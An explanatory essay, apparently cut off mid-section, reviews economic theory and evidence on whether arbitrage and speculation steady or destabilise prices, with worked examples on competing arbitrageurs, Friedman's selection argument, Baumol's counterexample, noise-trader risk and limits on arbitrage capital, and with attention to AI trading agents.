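# Arbitrage among AI trading agents: does it stabilise or destabilise markets?

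## What arbitrage is and how to tell whether it steadies a market

Arbitrage is buying something where it is cheap, selling the same thing, or something closely linked to it, where it is more expensive, and keeping the difference. *Strategic Financial Innovation in Segmented Markets* (Rahi and Zigrand, 2007) cites an account from as early as 1757 of the profits available to anyone who could trade between the exchanges of London, Amsterdam, Paris and a dozen other European cities. Computer programs now do much of this work, and some of the newer ones use artificial intelligence.

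Arbitrage affects even people who never practise it, because it moves prices. Buying where the price is low raises it, and selling where the price is high lowers it, so the two prices converge. Economists have long thought, for this reason, that arbitrageurs keep markets orderly. The reasoning is more convincing for a single careful trader than for many programs that spot the same mismatch at the same instant and all act on it, because together they may push the two prices past each other.

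### Three activities under one name

Textbooks define arbitrage as buying and selling the same security at the same time in two markets at different prices. Such a trade needs no capital and carries no risk. But Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argue in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost all real arbitrage needs capital and most of it is risky.

Trading between venues comes closest to textbook arbitrage. For example, an exchange-traded fund holds a basket of company shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange. Certain large brokers have the right to swap fund shares for the basket. When a fund share costs less than the basket, such a broker can buy the fund share, swap it and sell the basket with very little risk.

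Other investors can see the same discount but, as Rahi and Zigrand note, they have no right to make the swap. They have to buy the fund, sell the basket and wait for the two prices to meet. This is a convergence trade, a bet that linked prices will come back into line, and there is no guarantee that they will do so by any particular date. A discount that offers almost riskless profit to a firm with the right to swap can therefore be a gamble for other investors.

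Economists also use "arbitrage" to mean informed speculation on an asset's fundamental value, which is its worth based on the payments it will make, regardless of what others will pay for it. This kind of arbitrageur has no second price to sell against. The arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's own model do this. They know what an asset is worth and buy it when noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to its value, have pushed the price too low.

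A finding about one of these activities may not hold for another. For example, a program can close the price gap between two exchanges while both prices remain far from what the asset is worth.

### How trades move prices

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. In an example from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013), sellers offer 1,000 shares at $100.01 and another 1,000 at $100.02. A buyer who orders 1,500 shares at up to $100.02 gets 1,000 at the lower price and 500 at the higher one. The lowest remaining offer is then $100.02, a cent higher than before. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price, which here is one cent.

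Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread, the difference between their two prices. A market is liquid if people can trade a lot in it quickly without moving the price much. Narrow spreads and low price impact are the usual signs.

An arbitrageur often has to sell an asset it does not own. It does this by short selling, which means borrowing the asset, selling it, and later buying it back to return to the lender. Arbitrageurs also trade with borrowed money (leverage), and the lender can demand more cash when losses mount (a margin call). Futures exchanges similarly require cash from traders with losing positions. Shleifer and Vishny imagine two identical contracts on German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt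 and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If both prices move to 242,500, the trade earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there requires another 5,000 marks immediately. A trader who cannot pay must close the position at a loss, even though the prices were certain to meet eventually. *Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) adds that the cost of short selling, risk and a shortage of arbitrageurs' own capital also limit such trades.

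The arbitrageur may be a person or one of three kinds of program. Fixed-rule programs follow strategies that people wrote in advance. Reinforcement-learning programs learn a strategy by trial and error, from the rewards their actions bring. Language-model agents use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read prices, news and reports and decide what to do. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, a survey by Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), uses "agentic" only for systems that adapt and set their own intermediate goals, which excludes fixed-rule programs however fast they run.

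### What "stable" can mean

People can mean different things when they call a market stable. They may mean that price mismatches are small and brief, or that volatility is low, so prices move little over a minute or a day. Crashes have to be counted separately, because a market can be calm on average and still collapse once every few years. Liquidity is another measure. The hardest to observe is price informativeness, which is how closely prices track what is known about fundamental value. Dávila and Parlatore (2018), in *Identifying Price Informativeness*, estimate it as the weight an outsider should give to a stock's price when revising a belief about its payoffs. On a scale from zero to one, the median US stock scored only 0.02, with larger and more heavily traded companies scoring higher.

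These measures can diverge, as fast arbitrage shows. A futures contract in Chicago and an exchange-traded fund in New York both follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, so their prices should move together. Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how long mismatches between the two prices lasted. The median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Yet the median profit per contract stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout, apart from a rise in the 2008 financial crisis. Competition made the mismatches much shorter, but it did not make them smaller or steadily rarer. Their number rose and fell with market volatility.

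Liquidity probably suffered. When the Chicago price jumps, market makers' standing offers in New York are suddenly out of date, and faster traders take them before the market makers can cancel them. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, explains that market makers widen their spreads to cover the loss, and ordinary investors pay. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, estimate that such races account for roughly a third of the spread, and that a market design without them would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. Lower liquidity may also be linked to crashes, since Budish, Cramton and Shim observe that markets with few standing orders are more exposed to sudden collapses in single prices, known as "mini flash crashes".

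Lower volatility can accompany either a more or a less informative price. A price that nobody revised when news came in would hardly move, but it would be a useless guide to value. A price that jumps about because of noise traders is both volatile and uninformative. Dávila and Parlatore (2023), in *Volatility and Informativeness*, show that both patterns can occur. When prices already carry a lot of information, changes that add more also make them more volatile, but when prices carry little, added information goes with lower volatility. Most US stocks between 1963 and 2017 were in the low-information group, so for a typical stock falling volatility was a fair sign of a more informative price, though for some stocks it would have been a sign of a less informative one.

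### One gap and several traders

A small example shows how much depends on what arbitrageurs assume about each other. The same asset sells for $100 in venue A and $101 in venue B. Each unit traded moves the price by one cent in the venue where it trades. Write g for the gap ($1), L for the price move per unit (one cent) and Q for the total number of units that arbitrageurs buy in A and sell in B. Their buying raises the price in A by LQ and their selling lowers the price in B by LQ, so the gap left over is

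g − 2LQ.

All orders fill at the resulting prices, which means that the arbitrageurs together earn Q(g − 2LQ).

A lone arbitrageur earns the remaining gap on each extra unit, but trading that unit also narrows the gap on all the others. Profit is gQ − 2LQ², which peaks where g − 4LQ = 0, so the best choice is Q = g/(4L), or 25 units. The trader makes $12.50, and prices finish at $100.25 and $100.75, which leaves half the gap open. Trading 50 units would have closed the gap and earned nothing.

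The fraction of the gap left does not depend on L. If every trade moved prices twice as far, the lone arbitrageur would trade half as much and again leave half the gap. The profit would fall by half, though, which affects how many traders enter. *Gradual Arbitrage* (Oehmke, 2009) finds that if entry has a fixed cost, fewer arbitrageurs enter illiquid markets, so mismatches there last longer.

When N arbitrageurs trade at once, each correctly predicting what the others will do, a trader who expects the rest to trade R units picks q to maximise q(g − 2L(R + q)). This requires g − 2LR − 4Lq = 0. All N traders face the same problem, so R = (N − 1)q, and each trades q = g/(2L(N + 1)). Together they trade Ng/(2L(N + 1)), which reduces the gap from g to g/(N + 1). As N grows, their total profit shrinks towards zero. This is Cournot competition, named after the French economist who described it for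 producers in 1838. Rahi and Zigrand obtain the same fraction in a far more general model with many venues and assets, where the distance between prices in each venue and the arbitrageurs' own valuation falls to 1/(1 + N) of its original size.

Members of a perfect cartel do best by splitting the lone trader's profit of 25 units among themselves, so the gap left is g/2 however many of them there are. They might do this through tacit collusion, holding back for mutual profit without any agreement or communication. Bryzgalova, Pavlova and Sikorskaya (2023), in *Strategic Arbitrage in Segmented Markets*, found something similar in the options market, where some holders fail to exercise options when they should and so leave money for intermediaries to collect. Only 57% of these opportunities attracted any arbitrageur, and half of those attracted just one. In their model, traders who meet repeatedly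 maximise their combined profit by specialising in different markets. Entry costs could also explain why some arbitrageurs stayed out.

In the remaining case, each of the N traders acts as if alone. Each sees a gap of $1 and trades the lone trader's amount, g/(4L), or 25 units. Together they trade Ng/(4L), which leaves a gap of g(1 − N/2). This is an extreme form of crowding, in which many traders hold the same position without knowing how many others hold it.

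| Arbitrageurs | Allow for one another: gap left | Joint profit | Perfect cartel: gap left | Each trades as if alone: gap left | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | g/(N + 1) | Ng²/(2L(N + 1)²) | g/2 | g(1 − N/2) | Ng²(1 − N/2)/(4L) |
| 1 | 50¢ | $12.50 | 50¢ | 50¢ | $12.50 |
| 2 | 33¢ | $11.11 | 50¢ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 25¢ | $9.38 | 50¢ | −50¢ | −$37.50 |
| 4 | 20¢ | $8.00 | 50¢ | −$1.00 | −$100.00 |
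| 5 | 17¢ | $6.94 | 50¢ | −$1.50 | −$187.50 |
| 6 | 14¢ | $6.12 | 50¢ | −$2.00 | −$300.00 |

A negative gap means the traders have overshot, making venue A the more expensive one. Two blind traders happen to close the gap exactly and earn nothing. With three, the asset costs $100.75 in A and $100.25 in B, so the traders have bought at the higher price and sold at the lower. With three or more, they always lose money. According to an old argument, traders who lose money disappear. If that is right, blind traders should not last.

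However, profit is a poor guide to how closely prices agree. A lone arbitrageur makes $12.50 and three blind ones lose $37.50, but in both cases the prices at the two venues end up 50 cents apart.

If the blind traders respond to each new gap as they did to the first, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − N/2. With three traders, the gap changes sign and halves every round, so prices settle, though the traders lose money. With four, it alternates between $1 and −$1 indefinitely. With five, it changes sign and grows by half every round, from $1 to −$1.50, then $2.25, then about −$3.38.

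### What the example assumes

The overshoot in the example occurs because all the orders arrive at once, so several traders act on the same out-of-date price. Real order books process orders one at a time. If each blind trader could see the effect of the previous trade before acting, each would halve the remaining gap, and four of them would leave about 6 cents. That is less than the 20 cents that four well-informed rivals leave when they trade at the same time.

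The orders also carry no price limits. If every trader had refused to pay more than $100.50 in A or accept less than that in B, trading would have stopped at 50 units, with the prices equal. The result also depends on the rule that all units fill at the final price. If each unit filled at the market price at the moment it traded, a lone trader would keep trading until the gap closed.

In Oehmke's model, arbitrageurs can spread their trades over time, and part of the price impact fades. A single arbitrageur trades slowly and steadily, and with Oehmke's illustrative values, about a twelfth of the price gap remains at the end. Competing arbitrageurs rush to trade first, which closes the gap sooner and lowers their combined profit. The example leaves out fees, margin calls and news.

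Finally, the arbitrageurs in the example don't learn. Huck, Normann and Oechssler tested a similar model on people in *Stability of the Cournot Process* (2002). Theocharis had shown in 1960 that if competing firms each choose the best reply to the others' last output, total output oscillates steadily with three firms and swings ever more widely with four or more. (His thresholds are one lower than those above because firms set their whole output afresh each period, whereas the arbitrageurs add new trades to old ones.) The experiment put 48 people into markets of four firms for 40 periods. In half the markets, everyone could change output every period, and theory predicted that the total would eventually swing between 0 and 198 units. Instead, it averaged 84 over the last 20 periods, close to the equilibrium of 79.2, and the fluctuations shrank over time. The other markets had a built-in delay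 that theory predicted would stabilise them, but they behaved much the same as the markets without it.

The participants seem to have mixed best replies with imitation of the others' average output. This mixture damps the swings, but the experimenters calculated that the process stops converging once best replies carry four-fifths or more of the weight.

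## The claim that profitable speculation steadies prices, 1953 to 1986

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the argument that losing traders disappear its best-known form. According to the Cato Institute's *Milton Friedman Float or Fix*, he wrote "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates" as a memorandum in 1950, while a consultant to the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan. He published it as an essay in 1953. Friedman wanted governments to let currencies trade freely, and had to answer the objection, made by Ragnar Nurkse in 1944, that speculators would then destabilise exchange rates. The dispute has been hard to settle with data. *The Profitability of Speculators in Currency Futures Markets* (2004), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, attributes this to the scattered nature of ordinary currency trading, which leaves researchers without representative records.

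### Friedman's selection argument

Friedman wrote, in a passage quoted by Hart and Kreps (1986) in *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, that calling speculation destabilising is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money". The reasoning is that to widen a price swing, speculators must on average buy when the price is high and sell when it is low, which loses money. Carlson and Osler (1998), in *Rational Speculators and Exchange Rate Volatility*, add that Friedman expected speculators with better strategies to drive out the regular losers. Those who remain buy low and sell high, which pulls prices towards the middle.

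Buying high and selling low loses money as a matter of arithmetic. The rest of the argument holds only under certain conditions, the first of which concerns how the price would move without speculators. If it would fluctuate around a fixed level and always return to it, "high" and "low" have a clear meaning. But if that level can shift, a sensible speculator may buy a currency that is already above its old average.

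In Carlson and Osler's model, speculation dampens some exchange-rate movements and amplifies others. Importers and exporters trade currency for their business, while speculators also compare interest rates between countries. A number λ, between 0 and 1, rises with the amount of speculation. A passing disturbance to trade moves the exchange rate only 1 − λ times as much as it would without speculators, as Friedman expected. But a lasting change in the gap between the two countries' interest rates moves the exchange rate by λ/(1 − λ) times that change, because speculators all want the currency that now pays more. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the first multiplier from 0.5 to 0.1 and increases the second from 1 to 9. Carlson and Osler conclude that a little speculation steadies the exchange rate and a lot destabilises it. Ljungqvist (1993), in *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, similarly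 found that currency speculators dampen the effect of short-lived monetary shocks and amplify that of persistent ones.

For the claim to hold, losing speculators must also leave the market quickly. The four blind traders in the earlier example together lose $100 a round, so with $10,000 between them they could keep prices swinging for a hundred rounds.

And new losers must not replace the old ones. If 1,000 destabilising speculators arrive every year and each takes three years to run out of money, the market always contains about 3,000 of them. Selection ruins every one and their number never falls. (Work from 1990 onwards gave reasons why some noise traders might not be ruined at all.)

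### Baumol's counterexample

A single case of speculators who profit and still destabilise prices would disprove Friedman's claim as a universal rule. William Baumol tried to supply one in *Speculation, Profitability, and Stability* (1957). He took "stabilising" to mean that speculation makes price swings smaller and less frequent, and complained that most earlier mathematics on the subject was static, although stability concerns how prices move over time.

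The speculators in Baumol's example trade just after turning points. Nobody can be sure that a price has hit bottom until it starts to rise, so they buy after the upturn, and they sell once the price has started to fall. They make money, but their purchases add to a rise already under way, and their sales add to a fall.

A price cycle with simpler numbers than Baumol's shows how this can widen the swings. Without speculators, the price repeats the sequence $90, $96, $110, $104. As before, each unit traded moves the price by one cent. Speculators buy 100 units in the period after the trough and sell them in the period after the peak.

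| | Trough | After trough | Peak | After peak | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speculators | $90 | $96 | $110 | $104 | $20 |
| Speculators, whom customers ignore | $90 | $97 | $110 | $103 | $20 |
| Speculators, whom customers follow | $88 | $97 | $112 | $103 | $24 |

In the last row, ordinary customers notice the speculators' buying, fear that the price will keep rising, and buy an extra 200 units in the next period. In the period after the speculators sell, customers buy 200 fewer units. This raises the peak price by $2 and lowers the trough by $2.

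The speculators earn $6 a unit, or $600 a cycle. They buy below the average price of $100 and sell above it, as Friedman's good speculators do, but the price swing still grows by a fifth. The customers pay $4,800 more a cycle because they have moved 200 units of purchases from a price of $88 to a price of $112.

### What the replies established

If customers ignore the speculators, Friedman is right about this cycle, and the result is more general than the example. Lester Telser took up the question in *A Theory of Speculation Relating Profitability and Stability* (1959), to which Baumol replied in the same issue. Telser considered speculators who eventually sell everything they buy. Write b for the price without speculators in a given period, s for the units they buy (negative when they sell) and L for the price move per unit. The price becomes b + Ls. The purchases and sales add up to zero,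 so the average price stays the same. The speculators' profit, Π, is minus the sum of (b + Ls)s over all periods. A little algebra then shows that the sum of squared deviations of the price from its average changes by

−2LΠ − L²Σs².

This is negative whenever speculators trade and at least break even. In the cycle above it equals −12 − 2 = −14, so the sum falls from 232 to 218. (Speculators who lose a little can also steady prices, since the second term is negative whatever they earn.) When customers follow, the formula no longer applies, and the sum rises to 306.

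Michael Farrell showed in 1966 that, over two periods, profitable speculation steadies prices if other traders' demand falls continuously as the price rises. Over three or more periods, it is certain to do so only if that demand is a straight line. Both results require that today's demand not depend on past prices, a condition the hurrying customers don't meet. Lien corrected a mistake in Farrell's proofs and confirmed both results in *Profitable Speculation and Linear Excess Demand* (1984). Jesse and Radcliffe had already shown in *On Speculation and Price Stability under Uncertainty* (1981) that, with straight-line demand, the earlier findings hold even if speculators don't know what future demand will be.

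The result also depends on the slope of the line. In a second paper from the same year, *Speculation and Price Stability Under Uncertainty*, Lien let the slope vary at random from period to period. A monopolist speculator still steadies the market, and does best by halving every deviation from the average price, much as the lone arbitrageur closes half the gap between two venues. But profitable speculation can destabilise prices when speculators compete and their combined trades contain random errors. In Lien's example, the market is equally likely to be thin or nine times as deep. The speculators lose an average of 1.75 in a thin period, when their errors move the price a lot, and earn an average of 2.03 in a deep one, when they can trade a lot at little cost. They profit overall, yet the variance of the price rises from 1 to about 1.26. If the deep market were only twice as deep as the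 thin one, Lien's speculators could not both profit and destabilise prices.

Hart and Kreps objected on different grounds to the counterexamples of the 1950s and 1960s, observing that all of them needed either a few speculators large enough to influence the price or ordinary traders with irrational expectations. The customers in the cycle above are irrational in this sense, because anyone who understood the cycle would buy at the trough. The objection is fair if the question is whether rational markets can go wrong, but it is much weaker as a defence of real markets, which may well contain such customers. Baumol had treated how often speculation steadies prices in practice as a question for evidence.

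### Less stable prices without anyone's mistake

Hart and Kreps therefore gave everyone in their model rational expectations and the same information, and made each speculator too small to influence prices alone. They modelled a market for a storable commodity, such as wheat, with 100 new units arriving every period. Consumers usually pay $10 a unit for up to 100 units, but buy 130 only if the price drops to $9. In one period out of a hundred, demand is enormous and they pay $1,000 a unit. Speculators can store up to 50 units for one period, and two-fifths of what they store is wasted.

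A warning sign appears before every period of enormous demand, but also before one in eleven ordinary periods. Nine out of ten times it appears, it is a false alarm.

Suppose the sign appears while demand is ordinary. The speculators buy 50 units, which leaves consumers with 50 fresh units, or 80 if the speculators are also selling wheat they stored earlier. Both amounts are below 100, so the price stays at $10.

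What happens next depends on luck:

- With a probability of 10%, the enormous demand arrives. The speculators sell their 30 surviving units at $1,000 each.
- With a probability of 9%, demand is ordinary but the sign appears again. They sell the 30 units and buy another 50, and the price stays at $10.
- With a probability of 81%, demand is ordinary and there is no sign. They sell the 30 units and buy nothing. Consumers now have 130 units to absorb, and the price falls to $9.

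The original 50 units cost $500 and bring in about $3,246 on average, so buying them is obviously right even though it usually loses money. Without speculators, the price is always either $1,000 or $10. With them, it reaches $1,000 just as often, but about 8% of the time it drops to a new low of $9.

Hart and Kreps admit that they "cooked" the example. The stored wheat never lowers the peak because consumers will pay $1,000 for any quantity, and the limit on storage stops speculators from bidding up the price when they buy. In a less extreme market, speculators would lower the worst price spikes but add smaller fluctuations at other times. Carlson and Osler object that the model needs a very particular relationship between demand and the signals about it. Hart and Kreps had already argued that warnings of war, famine or radical change in technology often fit this pattern, in that they are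 mostly wrong but worth acting on. The evidence would also be hard to interpret. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a one-in-three chance that a 108-year record contains none. Someone studying a record without one would see prices move for no visible reason and might blame irrational traders.

Hart and Kreps could prove only a very weak kind of stability, in which the lowest price with speculators is no lower than the lowest price without them. This holds if demand in each period is independent of the last and speculators know nothing about the future. It also holds, at least approximately, if they can see far enough ahead. But for any fixed number of periods that speculators can foresee perfectly, there is some market in which their trading pushes the lowest price below what it would be without them. Traders with better forecasts can therefore make prices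 less stable.

Some people gain from the less stable prices in the wheat example. Consumers benefit from the occasional $9 price and speculators earn a profit, but wheat growers may lose.

Experience with floating currencies gave Friedman's claim little support. The industrial countries let their exchange rates float from 1973. *The Flexible Exchange Rate System* (1987), a review of the results, found heavy trading, short horizons and "an absence of stabilizing speculation". Exchange rates had become more volatile, and Carlson and Osler cite later studies that found no matching rise in the volatility of the underlying economies. This is evidence against the idea that speculators reliably smooth prices, though it does not show that they caused the swings.

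### How much mismatch has to remain

Even speculators who do steady prices cannot remove every mismatch. If they did, nobody could earn anything by looking for one, and because looking costs money, people would stop. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) modelled this argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In it, traders divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset's payoff has two parts. Anyone can learn the first by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn the second. Traders who have paid buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so the others can work out some of the news for free. They cannot work out all of it, because the supply of the asset also varies at random and moves the price. Traders go on buying information until those who have paid for it are no better off than those who have not. At that point, as long as some traders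 pay and others do not, the share of the learnable news missing from the price (one minus the squared correlation between the two) is

(e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n.

Here a measures how strongly traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by that of the unlearnable part. If n is 1 and a times c is 0.05, about 10.5% of the news is missing. Halving c, the cost of information, reduces this to about 5.1%.

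The formula does not include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation makes the price harder to read, but it also makes information more valuable, and the extra traders who then pay for information make the price exactly as informative as before. With no random variation, the model has no equilibrium. If anyone paid for the news, the price would reveal it to everybody, so each buyer would rather save the money, but if nobody paid, someone would gain by starting. Grossman and Stiglitz also show that trading falls towards zero as prices come close to revealing everything, because traders who hold nearly the same beliefs have little reason to trade with each other.

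The example of the two venues gives a similar result for arbitrage. Suppose each arbitrageur must spend F to find and exploit the gap, g. When N of them compete and allow for one another's trades, each earns g²/(2L(N + 1)²) before paying F. Others join until these earnings equal F, which leaves a gap of g/(N + 1) = √(2LF). If F is $2, four arbitrageurs enter and 20 cents of the gap remain. If F is 50 cents, nine enter and 10 cents remain. F must therefore fall by three-quarters to halve the remaining gap. The size of the original gap doesn't affect how much remains, because a larger gap attracts more arbitrageurs.

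Increasing the number of informed traders always makes prices more informative in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, but not in every model. Stein (1987) found that when new speculators enter a market, the traders already there may be able to infer less from the price, and prices can become less stable even though everyone is rational.

Grossman and Stiglitz's result also weakens the selection argument. After paying for their information, informed traders do no better than uninformed ones, so differences in profit do not favour the traders who correct prices. By 1986, then, economists could not infer from a speculator's profits that the speculator had steadied prices. The inference is safe if other traders' demand is a straight line of constant slope and does not depend on past prices. Selection reduces the number of destabilising traders only if they go broke faster than new ones arrive.

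## Why arbitrageurs may fail to correct prices, or make them worse, 1990 to 2003

Friedman assumed that people who know what an asset is worth will trade until its price matches that value. From 1990 onwards, several economists built models in which these traders leave the price wrong or push it further from the asset's value. Some of the reasons may not apply to trading programs, because they depend on a trader's fear or a client's patience. Others follow from the payoffs alone and would apply to any trader seeking a profit.

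### When other people's opinions are the risk

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, imagined two assets with no ordinary risk because both pay the same fixed dividend, r, for ever. Anyone can turn the first into cash at full value at any time, so its price never changes. The second exists in a fixed quantity, and its owners can only sell it to other investors. The arbitrageurs know that the two assets should have the same price because they pay the same dividend.

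Each investor buys when young and sells when old, one period later. A share m of them are noise traders, who misjudge the second asset's next price by an amount x. This error varies at random around an average x̄, with variance v. Arbitrageurs can see today's error but cannot predict the next one, which will affect the price at which they have to sell. If γ measures how strongly investors dislike risk, and fundamental value is 1, the price is

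p = 1 + m(x − x̄)/(1 + r) + mx̄/r − 2γm²v/(r(1 + r)²).

Suppose the asset is worth $100, r is 5% and half the investors are noise traders. Their error averages $1, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is also $1. The second term then raises the price by 48 cents for each dollar by which noise traders are more optimistic than usual today. The third adds a constant $10, because noise traders are optimistic on average and everyone expects them to stay that way.

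The last term is the discount investors demand for the risk that the next generation of noise traders will be more pessimistic. It would lower the price even if noise traders were right on average. If γ makes the discount $30, the average price is $80. Arbitrageurs know the asset is worth $100, but they don't buy more because the extra risk would outweigh the extra return.

Noise traders can profit from this. A buyer at the average price of $80 gives up $4 of interest and receives a $5 dividend, a gain of $1 a unit. Arbitrageurs hold 0.67 units each on average, while noise traders, who overrate the asset, hold 1.33. Their larger holding earns them an extra 67 cents a period, but they lose 33 cents of that because they buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high. Friedman expected this loss to ruin them, but they still earn 33 cents more than the arbitrageurs. The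 advantage disappears if they become so optimistic that they push the price up too far, and pessimistic noise traders never have it.

De Long and colleagues then let a few new investors in each generation copy whichever group had earned more. In their example, if noise traders start with more than a third of the market, they create enough risk to deter arbitrageurs, and the noise traders earn more and take over. With a smaller starting share, they create little risk, so arbitrageurs bet heavily against them and they dwindle.

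Noise traders die out if imitators consider risk as well as return. De Long and colleagues preferred to assume that imitators look only at returns, partly because investors often mistake the reward for taking risks for evidence of skill, and partly because Friedman's argument was about returns. They also warned that noise traders' average earnings could be high even if only a few were very rich and a great many were poor. *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors* describes another way for such traders to survive. If a company's share price affects its earnings, irrational buying can change what the shares are worth, and the buyers can sometimes earn a profit that isn't a reward for bearing risk.

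The arbitrageurs in the $80 example are implausibly risk-averse. Each would demand $1.50 a period to hold one unit of an asset whose price risk has a standard deviation of 48 cents. An extension of the model with uncertain dividends is more believable, because dividend risk also discourages large bets. In that version, the share of noise traders does not fall towards zero even when imitation is slow.

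Loewenstein and Willard raise a further, technical objection to the basic model, which Arnold and Brunner explain in *Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders*. If everyone knew that the price could never fall below, for example, $70, anyone who bought at $70 with borrowed money would pay $3.50 in interest, collect $5 and could not lose on the resale. Arbitrageurs would buy without limit, so the market could not settle at $70. The basic model therefore needs a price that can fall to any level, even below zero.

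Some evidence for the model comes from closed-end funds. Like exchange-traded funds, they hold a portfolio of shares, but nobody has the right to swap the fund's own shares for the portfolio. The fund's shares have usually sold for less than the portfolio is worth, at a discount that fluctuates. De Long and colleagues explain the average discount as compensation for the risk that it will widen. When a fund announces that investors will be able to redeem their shares, the discount narrows sharply. This fits the explanation, because investors who can redeem their shares don't have to rely on selling them to someone else, possibly at a wider discount.

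These arbitrageurs hold back because they fear risk and have short horizons. An arbitrageur who never had to sell could buy the cheaper asset, short the other and keep the difference. De Long and colleagues meant the short horizon to represent constraints such as regular reviews of fund managers' performance. A trading program does not fear risk, but it has the same reasons for caution if its firm limits its losses or makes it close positions by a certain date. The price at which it can sell also depends on other traders' opinions, as it does for a human.

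### Buying ahead of the trend followers

In that model, arbitrageurs always push the price in the right direction, but not far enough. If they have to sell soon, though, they may do better to follow Keynes's advice, quoted by De Long and colleagues, to "guess better than the crowd how the crowd will behave". *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), by the same four economists, examines this case in a market with positive-feedback traders, who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

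A numerical case, based on Arnold and Brunner's restatement of the model, has four periods:

- In period 0, the asset is worth $100 and sells for $100.
- In period 1, speculators learn good news that raises its expected payoff to $110. Nobody else knows yet.
- In period 2, the news reaches ordinary investors. Positive-feedback traders buy 20 units for every dollar by which the price rose in period 1.
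- In period 3, the asset pays out. The payoff is $110 on average, but the exact amount is uncertain until then.

Ordinary investors and speculators together sell 100 units for each dollar by which the price exceeds what they think the asset is worth, so each unit traded moves the price by one cent, as in the earlier examples. They don't sell more because the final payoff is risky.

Without speculators, nothing happens in period 1. The price rises to $110 in period 2, when the news comes out, and stays there until the payoff. Positive-feedback traders never act, because there is no earlier rise for them to follow.

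Speculators can work out the period 2 price, P, so they bid the period 1 price up to P, since any lower price would give them a certain profit. The rise makes positive-feedback traders buy 20(P − 100) units in period 2. Everyone else must sell them that many, so 100(P − 110) = 20(P − 100), and P = $112.50.

If speculators make up a fifth of the other traders, they buy 1,000 units in period 1 from ordinary investors, who think $112.50 is too much. In period 2, the ordinary investors learn the news and buy 800 back, while positive-feedback traders buy 250. The speculators sell them all 1,050 units and end up short 50 units of an asset that costs $2.50 more than it will pay on average. On average, the speculators make $125 and the positive-feedback traders lose $625. Ordinary investors, who are also short, gain the other $500.

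Profitable speculation has therefore pushed the price above any level it would otherwise have reached. Baumol's speculators did the same, but they waited for the price to turn, and other people happened to follow them. These speculators buy because they know that others will follow. In period 1, their buying makes the price more informative, leaving it $2.50 away from what an informed person would pay instead of $10 away, but it makes the price less accurate in the next period.

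The result is sensitive to timing. The effect of speculation reverses when Arnold and Brunner add one more trading date before the payoff, with no further news, and keep the assumption that positive-feedback traders respond only to the latest price change.

| | Period 0 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Extra period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing, no speculators | $100 | $100 | $110 | none |
| Original timing, speculators | $100 | $112.50 | $112.50 | none |
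| Extra date, no speculators | $100 | $100 | $110 | $112 |
| Extra date, speculators | $100 | $110 | $110 | $110 |

With the extra date, positive-feedback traders still buy in period 2, but in the next period they have no recent rise to respond to, so they sell. Speculators can go short in period 2 and buy back at the same price before the risky payoff, so they bear no risk and demand no premium. Without speculators, the price first rises when the news becomes public in period 2, the positive-feedback traders buy one period later, and the price overshoots by $2.

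Arnold and Brunner conclude that speculation most likely steadies prices. In their general version, the overshoot depends only on how strongly traders respond, at the last trading date, to the price rise that occurred when the news arrived. If traders spread their response over many past price changes, the overshoot is small. Their later work supports the original result more. Arnold and Brunner (2012), in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?*, added a second piece of news and found that the price may underreact to the first piece initially, but if it does, it overreacts later. They also question whether the extra $2.50 should be called a "bubble", since short sellers need it as payment for taking a risk. That may explain why the price is high, but trend followers still pay the extra amount.

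Positive-feedback trading can come from a belief that price trends will continue. Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues (2018) cite research in which American homebuyers expected house prices to rise faster where they had recently risen faster. Such trading can also occur without that belief, for example through a stop-loss order, which sells automatically when a price falls to a set level.

Speculators buy early purely for profit, and some learning programs have since found the strategy by trial and error. Risk aversion matters later, in period 2, when it limits how much speculators will sell short. A trader indifferent to risk would keep selling until the price fell to $110, so nobody would have paid $112.50 the period before. A program with no limit on its positions would therefore remove the overshoot, whereas one with a strict limit could help to cause it.

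### Clients who take their money out

So far the arbitrageurs have traded with their own money, but most professionals invest other people's. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients don't understand the arbitrageur's strategy and judge it by results. When the arbitrageur loses money, they can't tell whether he is incompetent or was unlucky because the price mismatch widened. A wider mismatch makes the trade more attractive, but it is reasonable for clients who can't rule out incompetence to withdraw some of their money.

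An asset is worth V, which arbitrageurs know, and its price will return to V in period 3. In periods 1 and 2, pessimistic noise traders lower the price by S₁ and S₂. Arbitrageurs start with funds F₁ per unit of the asset in existence and invest D₁ of this in period 1. The prices in the first two periods are then p₁ = V − S₁ + D₁ and p₂ = V − S₂ + F₂, as long as the mismatch lasts, and the funds available in period 2 are

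F₂ = F₁ − aD₁(1 − p₂/p₁).

The term in brackets is the fraction of the investment that the arbitrageurs have lost. If a is 1, their funds fall only by the amount they lost. If a is 2, clients withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost.

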